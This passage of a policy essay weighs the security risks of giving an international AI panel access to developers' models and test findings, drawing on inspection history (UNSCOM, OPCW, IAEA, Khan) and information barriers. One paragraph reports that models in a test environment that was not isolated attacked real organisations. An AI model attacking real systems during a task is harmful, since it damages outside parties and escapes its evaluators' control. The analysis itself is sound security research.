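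That breach seems to have contributed to another. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws, and restricted it to about 40 companies because it considered a general release too dangerous. A handful of people in a private chat group reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's online location with the help of details about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

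Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The reports describe people using the model, which is much less serious than copying its weights. But if Bloomberg's account is right, a chat group without state backing got past the restrictions on one of the most closely held models of its time within a day.

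David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have breached the model too, but this is a guess, since the only evidence he offered was the chat group's success.

The closest parallel to a panel is an outside evaluator, and one had a serious failure in 2026, though nobody has reported that it lost any secrets. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers, ran a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. Some models attacked real organisations during what should have been an exercise. According to SC Media's commentary on the incidents, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic found three such cases in a review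 of more than 141,000 test runs. Irregular traced its customers' incidents to a single fault in one test scenario and fixed it.

This was a failure of isolation and not a theft, but a connection that lets a model out could also let data out. Only a review of past runs uncovered Anthropic's cases. Irregular's business is building test environments. An international panel that set up its own would start with less experience and hold material that more people wanted to steal.

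### How well developers protect themselves

The size of the existing risk depends mostly on the developers' own security. RAND, an American research institute, has proposed five security levels for model weights, defined by the kind of attacker each should keep out. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the fifth the top-priority operations of the most capable intelligence services. A developer worried about the United States or China therefore needs one of the top two levels.

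The Federation of American Scientists reports that specialists who met in Washington thought many frontier AI companies in 2025 protected themselves more like universities or startups than like holders of nationally sensitive technology. They thought this left the companies exposed to hackers, disloyal staff, and break-ins they might not discover for a long time. The specialists didn't grade anyone on RAND's scale, but a company that can't withstand a dishonest employee falls short of the third level.

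The report names no companies, and developers have had more than a year to improve since the meeting. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, co-organised and helped fund it. Even so, the complaint is common. Arnold (2025), a political scientist, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely targeting American AI labs" and that secure data centres take years to build. He draws on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI for the claim that Chinese spies can probably already reach model weights. However, he doesn't identify a specific theft of weights, and the one prosecution he mentions appears to be Ding's.

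There is good evidence that developers are vulnerable and that some thefts and leaks have happened, but little public evidence about how often states succeed at spying on them. Successful spying usually stays secret, so the known cases are a minimum. They are also probably a biased sample, because an employee who starts a company with stolen files and advertises it to investors is easier to catch than one who quietly sends the files to an intelligence service.

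### The argument that a panel adds little

If rivals can already hack, recruit and distill, giving 40 more people access may hardly matter. Lindner estimates that thousands of people could use Mythos Preview, so adding a whole UN panel would have increased the number by a few per cent at most. Distillation doesn't require an insider. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) claims that distillation is the core of the accused companies' development strategy and lets them train a frontier model significantly faster and more cheaply.

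Secrets in this field also lose value quickly. Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, so someone who steals an American model's weights today gets roughly what would have been free in about half a year. For now, this roughly limits what a theft is worth to a Chinese competitor, though that limit may weaken if other companies follow Alibaba and stop publishing their weights.

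But six months may be a long time. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He was talking about winning a race, and someone who doubts that there is a race worth winning needn't agree. A government that does agree can't consistently treat a theft that saves its rival six months as minor.

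A panel with deep access would also see models before outsiders could distill them. Suppose a developer shows the panel a model three months before release, and a dishonest member passes a competitor enough outputs to distill it. That competitor would gain up to three months over one that waits for the release, which is nearly half of the present gap. Leaked findings about hazardous capabilities can be used immediately, however far behind the thief's own country is in AI.

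The headcount comparison is also weaker than it looks. A developer chooses its employees, monitors them on its network, and can dismiss or sue them, but it would have no say over whom the General Assembly appoints. A panel member might also see secrets from several developers, whereas Ding could take only Google's. An intelligence service might well rather recruit a panel member than an ordinary engineer.

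The main weakness of the argument that "rivals already have it" is that it applies to China, and perhaps Russia, but not to most of the 37 countries with a member on the UN panel. A middle-sized state may have no realistic chance of breaking into OpenAI and no AI company able to run a large distillation campaign, so a panel member could be its best or only route. Participants in the Washington meeting also warned that stolen models could help countries and groups that can't train such models themselves. A panel may therefore add little to the risk from China, the state people worry about most, but a lot to the risk from states that hardly come up in the debate.

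### An illustrative sum

Simple arithmetic helps to show how the existing risk and the added risk interact. The percentages below are invented. Suppose that a secret has a probability *p* of being stolen within a year by routes that have nothing to do with the panel, and that the panel adds an independent probability *q*. The secret stays safe only if both kinds of theft fail to happen, so the total risk is:

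1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With *p* at 30% and *q* at 5%, the secret has a 70% chance of surviving the other routes and a 95% chance of surviving the panel. Multiplying the two gives a 66.5% chance of surviving both, so the total risk is 33.5%. The panel adds 3.5 percentage points rather than 5 because in some cases where the panel leaks the secret, someone else would have stolen it anyway.

Now suppose developers improve their security until *p* is also 5%.

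| | Risk without a panel | Risk with a panel | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security at developers | 30% | 33.5% | 3.5 points |
| Strong security at developers | 5% | 9.75% | 4.75 points |

In the first row, the panel raises the risk by about an eighth, which a government might accept in return for better evidence. In the second row, the same panel nearly doubles the risk. Over the three years of a UN panel member's term, the risk would rise from 66% to 71% in the first row and from 14% to 26% in the second.

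The better developers protect their secrets, the larger the panel's share of the remaining risk. The argument that spies have already stolen everything is a reasonable defence of a panel only while developers' security is poor, and developers and governments are trying to improve that security. A panel designed for today's conditions could become the weakest point in a few years, even if it operates exactly as it does now.

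The risk a panel adds can be acceptable even when security is strong. With strong security and a panel, the total risk is 9.75%, less than a third of the risk with weak security and no panel. Admitting the panel would undo about a fifth of the reduction in risk from strengthening security, so a government that cared only about keeping the secret would do far more good by pressing developers to improve their security than by keeping the panel out.

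The sum assumes that the two risks are independent, which they probably aren't. Intelligence services go after the easiest targets. If developers became much harder to steal from, services would put more effort into panel members, and *q* would rise as *p* fell. If *q* reached 10%, the total in the second row would be 14.5%, almost three times the risk without a panel. The sum also assumes that a second theft does no further harm. That is roughly right if the same government steals the same file twice, but wrong if China already has the file and a terrorist group gets it next.

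The numbers would also differ for each kind of secret. Strong security could make weights very hard to steal, and a panel could do most of its work without holding a copy. Hundreds of employees may know algorithmic secrets, and some of those employees will change jobs, so *p* would stay high even with strong security, and a panel's share would stay modest. The second row fits hazardous capability findings best, because a developer can confine the full record of a dangerous test to a few people, and a panel would want to read that record most.

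### Nobody knows the panel's figure

The panel's 5% is the weakest number in the sum. Neither panel has held a developer's secrets, so there is no record of how often members leak them. The RUSI taskforce's ratings don't estimate how likely a theft is, and Hurel and colleagues themselves call the security risks of outside access "poorly mapped".

If all 40 members of the UN panel could read a document, and each had the same independent chance of leaking it in a year through treachery, carelessness or a hacked account, that chance would have to be about 0.13%, or one in 780, to keep the overall chance of a leak that year to 5%. This is a demanding standard for busy academics and company employees, and the calculation leaves out the staff.

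If each member's chance were 1%, the panel's would be 33%, and total risk would rise from 30% to 53% even for a developer with weak security. With only five readers at 1% each, the panel's chance would fall to 4.9%.

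## Have international inspection bodies been used for spying?

No AI panel has held a developer's secrets, but other international bodies have held governments' secrets for decades, and states have spied on those bodies and used them to spy. Their record shows three ways secrets can leak. A member state can use the body as cover for its own spying, someone can attack the body to get its files, or a person can learn something through shared work and take that knowledge back to their own country. The record is not enough to estimate how likely a leak from an AI panel is.

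### American spying through UNSCOM

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had lost the war and had to admit its inspectors. UNSCOM depended on governments, especially the United States, for much of its equipment and expertise.

Iraq hid weapons from the inspectors, and UNSCOM wanted to listen in on the units hiding them. Lippman and Gellman's *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999) says that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried off-the-shelf radio equipment into Iraq and sent what it picked up to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The same units protected President Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful for much more than finding weapons. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*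 says that Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said the information had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe first reported allegations that the United States had used UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection body in Iraq, to spy on the country. The Globe's article was *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999). Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, denied that his team had facilitated spying. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that the Clinton administration confirmed it had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request, and that officials described the intelligence the United States received as a by-product of the inspections.

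"By-product" fairly describes that operation, but not the one that Gellman (1999) revealed in the Washington Post two months later. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras, and its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996. It then began, with Iraq's consent, to send the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which American technicians built and maintained. According to Gellman's sources, the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden extra antennas in the relay stations and put some of the stations near hubs of Iraqi military communications.

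The antennas picked up ordinary Iraqi army communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. These signals travelled in narrow beams between hilltops and were hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

US officials said they kept the operation from UNSCOM's chairmen because they didn't want their access to depend on a multinational body that might stop working. They knew that discovery could discredit international arms control, but decided the intelligence was worth the risk because discovery was unlikely. That decision matters more for an AI panel than the antennas do. The United States risked UNSCOM's reputation despite being one of its strongest supporters. It voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, so it would have even less reason to protect that body.

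The evidence is stronger for the radio scanning, which the US government confirmed, than for the hidden antennas, which are known only from anonymous officials and documents that Gellman described. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM before Butler, told Gellman he didn't believe the antenna story, because Iraqi technicians kept taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. But American spokesmen who had earlier denied placing agents on UN teams declined to repeat the denial. The White House wouldn't discuss whether UNSCOM had known, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Gellman's account is probably right, but nobody has proved it publicly.

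UNSCOM's precautions didn't expose the antennas, though some of its technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission that they couldn't trace. An Iranian agent in Baghdad told Tehran that the Americans might be running a listening operation from the UN's headquarters in the city. Britain intercepted his message and asked the US National Security Agency about it, but got no explanation. An AI panel could face a similar risk if it ran testing software supplied by one government, because the software could do its stated job and also collect intelligence.

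The spying did not by itself end the inspections. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December air strikes, weeks before newspapers first reported the spying. But the reports made it much harder to send the same body back. Butler announced in February 1999 that he wouldn't seek another term. A UN review panel then urged UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts lent by governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and UN weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

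The UN's AI panel, whose members serve as individuals, is already closer to following that advice than the International AI Safety Report is. The advice would have kept American technicians away from the relay stations, but it offers less protection against a member whom a government recruits later.

### The Russian team outside the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Netherlands expels four Russian military intelligence agents*, in 2018 the OPCW was investigating the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and an attack in Douma, Syria. Britain blamed Russia for the poisoning. Russia is a voting member of the OPCW, but membership didn't entitle it to read the investigators' files.

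On 10 April 2018, four men arrived in the Netherlands on Russian diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers. Three days later, Dutch military intelligence stopped them near the OPCW's offices, and they tried to destroy their phones. According to DutchNews.nl (2018), the boot of their hire car held an antenna pointed at the building and devices for intercepting login details. The men also had €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, and a taxi receipt from the headquarters of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

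The Netherlands expelled the men and published its evidence in October. Russia's foreign ministry denied the allegations, according to a CBS News report reprinted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2018). No court has tried the four men, but equipment in a car boot is much stronger evidence than claims from anonymous officials. The attempt failed, and the OPCW continued its investigations.

The OPCW was protected by a capable host country. The Dutch services were watching the street outside and caught the team with British help. The UN's AI panel does most of its work by video call. A team like the GRU's would need to get near only one member, and no host country could watch the homes, hotels and university offices of all 40.

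### Iran and the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For more than 20 years, Iran has accused it of leaking confidential information. In a letter circulated as the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran's ambassador traced the complaint to September 2005. Iran wrote then that Western media regularly obtained the agency's confidential reports before its governing board met to discuss them. It also asked the agency to bear in mind that someone might attack Iran's nuclear sites.

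The complaint about the press is well founded. NDTV's syndicated story *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reports that Reuters saw another confidential report on Iran, which the agency sent to its member states on 31 May 2025. The inspectors may not be to blame, because anyone in the governments that received the report could have passed it on. An AI panel that sent confidential drafts to governments for comment should expect similar leaks.

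Iran's more serious accusation is that the agency passes its secrets to enemies, who use them for assassinations and bombings. Eurasia Review's *Iran Urges IAEA To Protect Confidential Data On Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman once said leaks had led to the assassination of several nuclear scientists. In June 2025 Iranian media published papers that Iran claimed to have taken from Israel. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that, according to unnamed sources, the papers showed Iran's confidential letters to the agency had reached Israel. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) said the first batch contained no concrete evidence, though Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and therefore not a neutral source.

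Other claims are less credible. In July 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of Iran's parliament, said that searches kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes. He called it "a fact, not a slogan" that the inspectors were spies (Iran International, *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges*, 2025).

The IAEA has long maintained that it protects what its inspectors learn, and it has stood by inspectors whom Iran rejected. But it has admitted one lapse. According to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025 and took back to Vienna some pages of design information about part of the plant's interior, which they should have left in the agency's workspace at the plant. The agency returned the pages to Iranian officials on 26 May and expressed regret, but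 said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

Iran barred the two inspectors, which the agency called unjustified because they had not breached confidentiality. In June, less than a month after the pages came back, the United States bombed Fordow. Nothing suggests that the pages played any part in the bombing, but it's understandable that Iran kept raising the matter.

The agency has also accused Iran, saying in a May 2025 report that it had conclusive evidence Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this dated back a few years. Iran called the charge slanderous and complained, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the agency had offered no proof. If the agency is right, Iran was spying on its inspectors, presumably to learn what they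 knew and suspected. An AI developer or its government could have the same motive to read a panel's files, since they would show which faults the panel had found and which it had missed.

Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency in July 2025. In September 2026, Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors had been unable to check Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium at the bombed sites for more than a year, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The newspaper reports that Iran refuses access because it says the agency would pass secrets to its attackers. But Iran's ambassador told the board that week that the military attacks had made safe access impossible, and he didn't mention leaks (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). IRNA, the Iranian government's news agency, had repeated the leak accusation a day earlier in *Iran warns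 IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026).

The war is probably the main reason for the breakdown, with the alleged leaks as a supporting argument. Even so, Iran has been able to use an accusation that it hasn't proved and the agency can't disprove. Iran has a treaty obligation to admit inspectors, whereas a developer that let an AI panel in voluntarily could end the arrangement on a suspicion.

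### What A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands

The Urenco case shows what one person can take from shared technical work, though Urenco was a business, not an inspection body. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded it in the early 1970s to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to separate out the isotope used in reactors and bombs. In 1972 a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had lived in Europe for about a decade and spoke Dutch and German.

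In late 1974 the firm asked Khan to translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge, and he spent more than two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. A colleague grew suspicious, and in 1975 the firm moved Khan to less sensitive work. That December he went to Pakistan and stayed. He knew the designs and the companies that supplied the parts, and Pakistan used that knowledge to build its own enrichment plant.

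A German television report made the affair public in 1979. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because the authorities hadn't served the summons properly. Although Khan denied stealing anything, Pakistan's early centrifuges followed Urenco's designs so closely that few specialists doubt where they came from.

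Urenco survived Khan's theft and still enriches uranium, but other countries were harmed because his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In the 1970s the Dutch had more obvious spies to worry about than a translator from Pakistan, which had no enrichment industry. His case is the best historical example of the danger from middle-sized states whose only access to frontier AI systems might be through a panel member. A rule admitting only citizens of Urenco's three partner countries would have stopped him, but an international panel can't adopt such a rule.

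### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began an exchange with their Chinese counterparts. The scientists worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on ways to verify arms control treaties, but weapon design was off limits. In July 1998 they demonstrated some of the equipment together in Beijing.

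The exchange collapsed the following year. In May 1999 a US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published the Cox Report. It alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads, and that scientific visits were one of the ways China collected secrets. China denied stealing anything. Later that year scholars at Stanford University, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, criticised the report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions.

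US intelligence agencies had published a more cautious assessment in April. They concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme by steering it away from less promising designs. But they didn't know whether China had any blueprints, and they couldn't separate the contribution of spying from that of conferences, published papers, contact with foreign scientists and China's own research.

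No public evidence shows that a weapon secret passed through the exchange. The best-known alleged theft, of information about the W-88 submarine warhead, would have happened before the exchange began. Investigators settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, who spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to China, and the judge apologised to him.

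This case is the closest of the five to a panel of American and Chinese AI scientists, and the exchange ended without anyone showing that it had leaked information. A panel could likewise follow every rule and still lose its access because of a theft elsewhere. Its Chinese members, and perhaps its Chinese-American members, would be the first suspects.

### How far the comparison holds

These cases are well known because something went wrong or someone alleged that it had, which is not true of most inspections. Iran's note of June 2025 cites 493 inspections on its territory in 2024 alone, and the lapse admitted in 2025 involved a few pages. This suggests that scandals are rare, but spying could be more common because some of it may go undetected.

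The inspectors also had an advantage that an AI panel would lack, because they mostly looked at objects. Someone who sees a missile or a row of centrifuges learns something, but can't take the machine home and would need a factory to build one. The record of weapons inspection is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the inspected item were a file. The closer parallels are the cases in which the secret was information: the agency reports that reached the press, the pages from Fordow, and above all Khan's designs.

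Even with good designs, Pakistan needed from 1975, when Khan left the Netherlands, until the 1980s to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. It had to buy special steel, motors and valves abroad, which gave other governments a chance to notice the purchases and block some of them. By contrast, a thief with a model's weights, the code and enough chips could run the model the same day. Someone with a leaked method for getting past a model's safeguards wouldn't even need the chips. In both cases, a government that discovered the leak would have little time to respond.

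On the other hand, stolen software may lose value faster. Khan left with designs from the early 1970s, and his network could still sell centrifuges based on them to Libya a quarter of a century later. If Chinese developers are only about six months behind American ones, stolen weights will be worth much less to them within a year. An algorithmic secret may keep its value somewhat longer, because a training method can remain useful after the model it produced is obsolete. Like the warhead information in the American assessment, it might help a competitor mainly by showing which approaches to skip.

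Some hazardous capability findings, such as a correct answer about how to make a chemical or biological weapon, are as easy to copy as software and stay useful for as long as a centrifuge design. A finding that a panel member took home would also fill fewer pages than the centrifuge documents A.Q. Khan translated.

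## How have treaty bodies let rivals inspect without learning secrets?

The treaties and agreements that admit foreign inspectors also restrict who can come and what they can learn. Without these limits, no state would let inspectors into its missile factories or chemical plants.

### The right to refuse an inspector

Under the IAEA's model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, the agency needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends. The agency's head proposes a person in writing, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse, according to slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). If the state refuses, the agency has to propose someone else. The state can withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its governing board.

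Iran used this right in September 2023. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, who had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement allowed it. Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). The ministry didn't accuse these inspectors of spying.

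A state can use its veto over inspectors to punish other governments or remove those who best understand its equipment. The veto does little against a good spy, because a government can refuse only the people it already suspects.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, makes the veto over inspectors harder to abuse. Each member receives a list of inspectors and has 30 days to object to any of them. It can still object later, but it can't remove someone from a team once it knows the team is coming. If one member demands an inspection of another, no citizen of either country can serve on the team.

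### Experts from countries that already have the bomb

Some secrets are too dangerous for most inspectors to see. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA's inspectors typically include citizens of more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons. A bomb design could help any of those countries build a weapon. One solution is to show the design only to inspectors from nuclear-armed countries, who would learn little that their governments don't already know.

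South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and it invited the IAEA to check. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that "nuclear weapons experts" assisted the agency's team, and that South Africa showed the leftover bomb components to only some of the team's members. Kelley, an American weapons engineer then working for the agency, investigated the weapons claim over about 30 days.

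In practice the limit on nationality wasn't strict. The head of the team, Demetrius Perricos, was Greek. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations recorded by an American government laboratory, he recalls that South Africa offered to show the weapon records to him and one person from a nuclear-weapon state. The records were in Afrikaans, which he couldn't read, so he took a Norwegian colleague who had lived in Belgium and could follow it. Although both men came from countries without nuclear weapons, they spent about four days in a vault checking which parts came from which bomb.

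The team recommended destroying every remaining component, photograph and drawing that could reveal the design. Perricos describes filling trucks with the programme's papers and burning them in the desert. That protected the design, but it also means nobody can check the team's work. The agency also lost its own files on the day-to-day inspections and, according to Kelley, shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.

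In Libya the agency applied the limit more strictly. Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had a set of bomb drawings from Pakistan. Only two inspectors, Kelley and a French weapons engineer, studied them, and they had one day to do it. The drawings then went to the United States and Britain because the IAEA had no secure way to store them. The two inspectors used what they had learned to list the equipment Libya would have needed, and looked for it at about 20 sites.

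They could say publicly that the drawings showed an arrangement "consistent with an implosion nuclear weapon", but their security obligations prevented them from confirming or denying that the design was accurate. Every other government had to trust one Frenchman and one American, less than a year after the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that didn't exist.

### Two versions of Iraq's declaration

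The best-known use of a nationality limit applied to Iraq's declaration on its weapons programmes, a document of about 12,000 pages that it gave the UN in December 2002. On 6 December the Security Council decided that UN experts should screen the declaration before any member read it. Two days later the Council's presidency, held by Colombia, instead released the full text to members with the expertise to assess its proliferation risks, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002). Those were the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), which are also the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

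The United States took the document to Washington and copied it for the other four permanent members of the Security Council. The UN's inspectors edited the chemical and biological parts, and the IAEA edited the seven nuclear volumes. The Council's ten elected members received the edited version on 17 December, more than a week after the permanent five had the unedited one, Dawn reported.

The elected members were angry. Syria's ambassador said the decision contradicted "every kind of logic the Security Council used to work on", according to Dawn's *US action angers UNSC members*. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) reports that he later attended a closed meeting on the declaration but didn't take part, because he couldn't evaluate a text he had seen only in edited form. It also reports that Britain's ambassador told reporters after the meeting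 there was "no doubt" that the declaration left things out. Editing the declaration may have protected bomb designs, but it left ten Council members unable to check a claim that was helping to justify a war.

The precaution also depended on the permanent members keeping the information secret. After the 2003 invasion, a US Army office put unredacted parts of an earlier Iraqi nuclear declaration on its website. Kelley reports that the IAEA's Iraq office asked the United States to remove them because they contained information on bomb design.

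Limiting inspectors by nationality works best when several rival states already know the same secret. No such group of states exists for AI, because frontier developers keep their methods secret from each other as well as from foreign governments.

### Managed access to chemical plants

Inspectors of chemical plants have a different problem, because most of the secrets are commercial. A pharmaceutical company doesn't want any competitor, foreign or domestic, to learn its process. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this partly through its Confidentiality Annex, which sets rules for the OPCW and its inspectors.

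The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The OPCW must give a country 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about it. If an employee leaks information, the OPCW's head investigates and can discipline them or, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can hear the case. But the OPCW itself isn't liable for what its staff leak, so a company that loses a trade secret can't expect compensation from it.

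The treaty also provides for managed access, which lets the inspected side hide things unrelated to the inspection. The most detailed rules cover challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice at any site in another. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can have inspectors choose a sample of buildings to visit instead of seeing them all, and can admit only one inspector to the most sensitive parts. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it isn't breaking the treaty. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against a member determined to cheat.

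OPCW inspectors have tested a narrower version of this approach in routine inspections. A chemical sample can contain ingredients and impurities that reveal how a company makes its product. To protect that information, inspectors can use an instrument in "blinded" mode. The instrument separates the sample into its compounds and compares each one with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, but the software shows only the matches, so a secret ingredient that isn't in the library never appears on the screen.

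But the library might also omit a new weapon. The treaty's lists of chemicals didn't include the Novichok nerve agents until members added them in 2019, after the attack on Sergei Skripal.

The US Senate did not think these protections were enough. When it approved the convention in April 1997, it required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Congress put the ban into law the following year and also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

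The senators' worry about sending samples abroad was reasonable, because a sample's owner can't control what a foreign laboratory tests it for. But the OPCW normally sends disputed samples to at least two independent laboratories so that nobody has to trust the inspected country's own chemists. Critics pointed out that if the United States could refuse to send samples abroad, any other country could claim the same exemption, including one the United States suspected of cheating.

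The nuclear rules are similar. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state keep its most sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can come back to examine it. This protection depends on how inspectors handle the information, as the pages carried from Fordow to Vienna showed. The United States also applies managed access at home, and its civilian nuclear regulator, the NRC, has procedures for IAEA inspectors who check licensed companies' declarations.

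### How a machine can answer yes or no

Managed access doesn't help when the secret is what inspectors need to check. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each will want proof that the other's containers hold real warheads, not dummies. A detailed measurement of a warhead's radiation would prove it is real, but would also reveal something about its design.

An information barrier is meant to solve this. The equipment measures the object but shows the inspectors only an agreed answer. A typical procedure would go as follows:

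1. Both sides agree on a question, for example whether a container holds more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. They define "weapons-grade" as less than 0.1 grams of the isotope plutonium-240 for each gram of plutonium-239.
2. The host places the closed container in a shielded cabinet with the detectors. The inspectors check the container's seal and number but never see inside.
3. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays, from which a computer calculates the ratio of the two isotopes. Another detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 emits them in bursts, so the count gives its mass.
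4. The computer works out the total and compares it with the agreed limits. It turns on a green light if the object passes and a red light if it doesn't.
5. The computer erases the readings. If anyone opens the cabinet during the measurement, the power cuts out and the data are lost.

Suppose the equipment finds 0.2 kilograms of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06. Ignoring other isotopes, the total is:

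0.2 + 0.2 / 0.06 ≈ 3.5 kilograms

The light turns green. It would also have turned green for 2.1 or 5 kilograms of plutonium, so the inspectors don't learn how much the warhead uses.

Inspectors could work out the mass if they were free to change the limit they ask about. If they knew the mass was between 0 and 8 kilograms, they could ask whether it was above 4, then above 2 or 6 depending on the answer, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten answers would give them the mass to within 8 grams. Both sides therefore have to fix the limits in advance and not change them.

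### Why both sides have to trust the box

The host worries that the equipment might secretly store or transmit the measurement. The inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to show a green light for any object. These fears make it hard to decide who should build the equipment, and each side will want to examine it after the other has had it. But once it has measured a real warhead, the host can't let the inspectors take it apart, because traces of the data might remain.

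One solution is to build several copies. If the host supplies ten, the inspectors can pick one at random for the measurement and dismantle the other nine. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 90% chance that the inspectors will dismantle it. If it has rigged more than one, they are certain to dismantle a rigged copy. They might not recognise it, though, because a modern processor has billions of transistors and a hidden change to a few of them could be almost impossible to find. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton therefore built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 chip used in early Apple computers. It has only a few thousand transistors, so outsiders can examine all of them.

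The inspectors can also test the equipment on plutonium samples whose masses both sides know, some just above the limit and some just below it. This shows that the equipment works during the test, but not that it will behave the same way when a warhead is inside.

Inspectors in Iraq solved a simpler version of this problem shortly before the 2003 invasion. A French-led team copied the hard drives of trading companies, and the Iraqis had reason to fear that someone would later plant evidence in the copies. So the team made two copies of each drive, gave one to Iraq under seal, and computed a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. Kelley explains that either side could then prove tampering without trusting the other. But the inspectors could still read everything on the drives, so the method did not protect Iraqi secrets.

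### The trials with warheads

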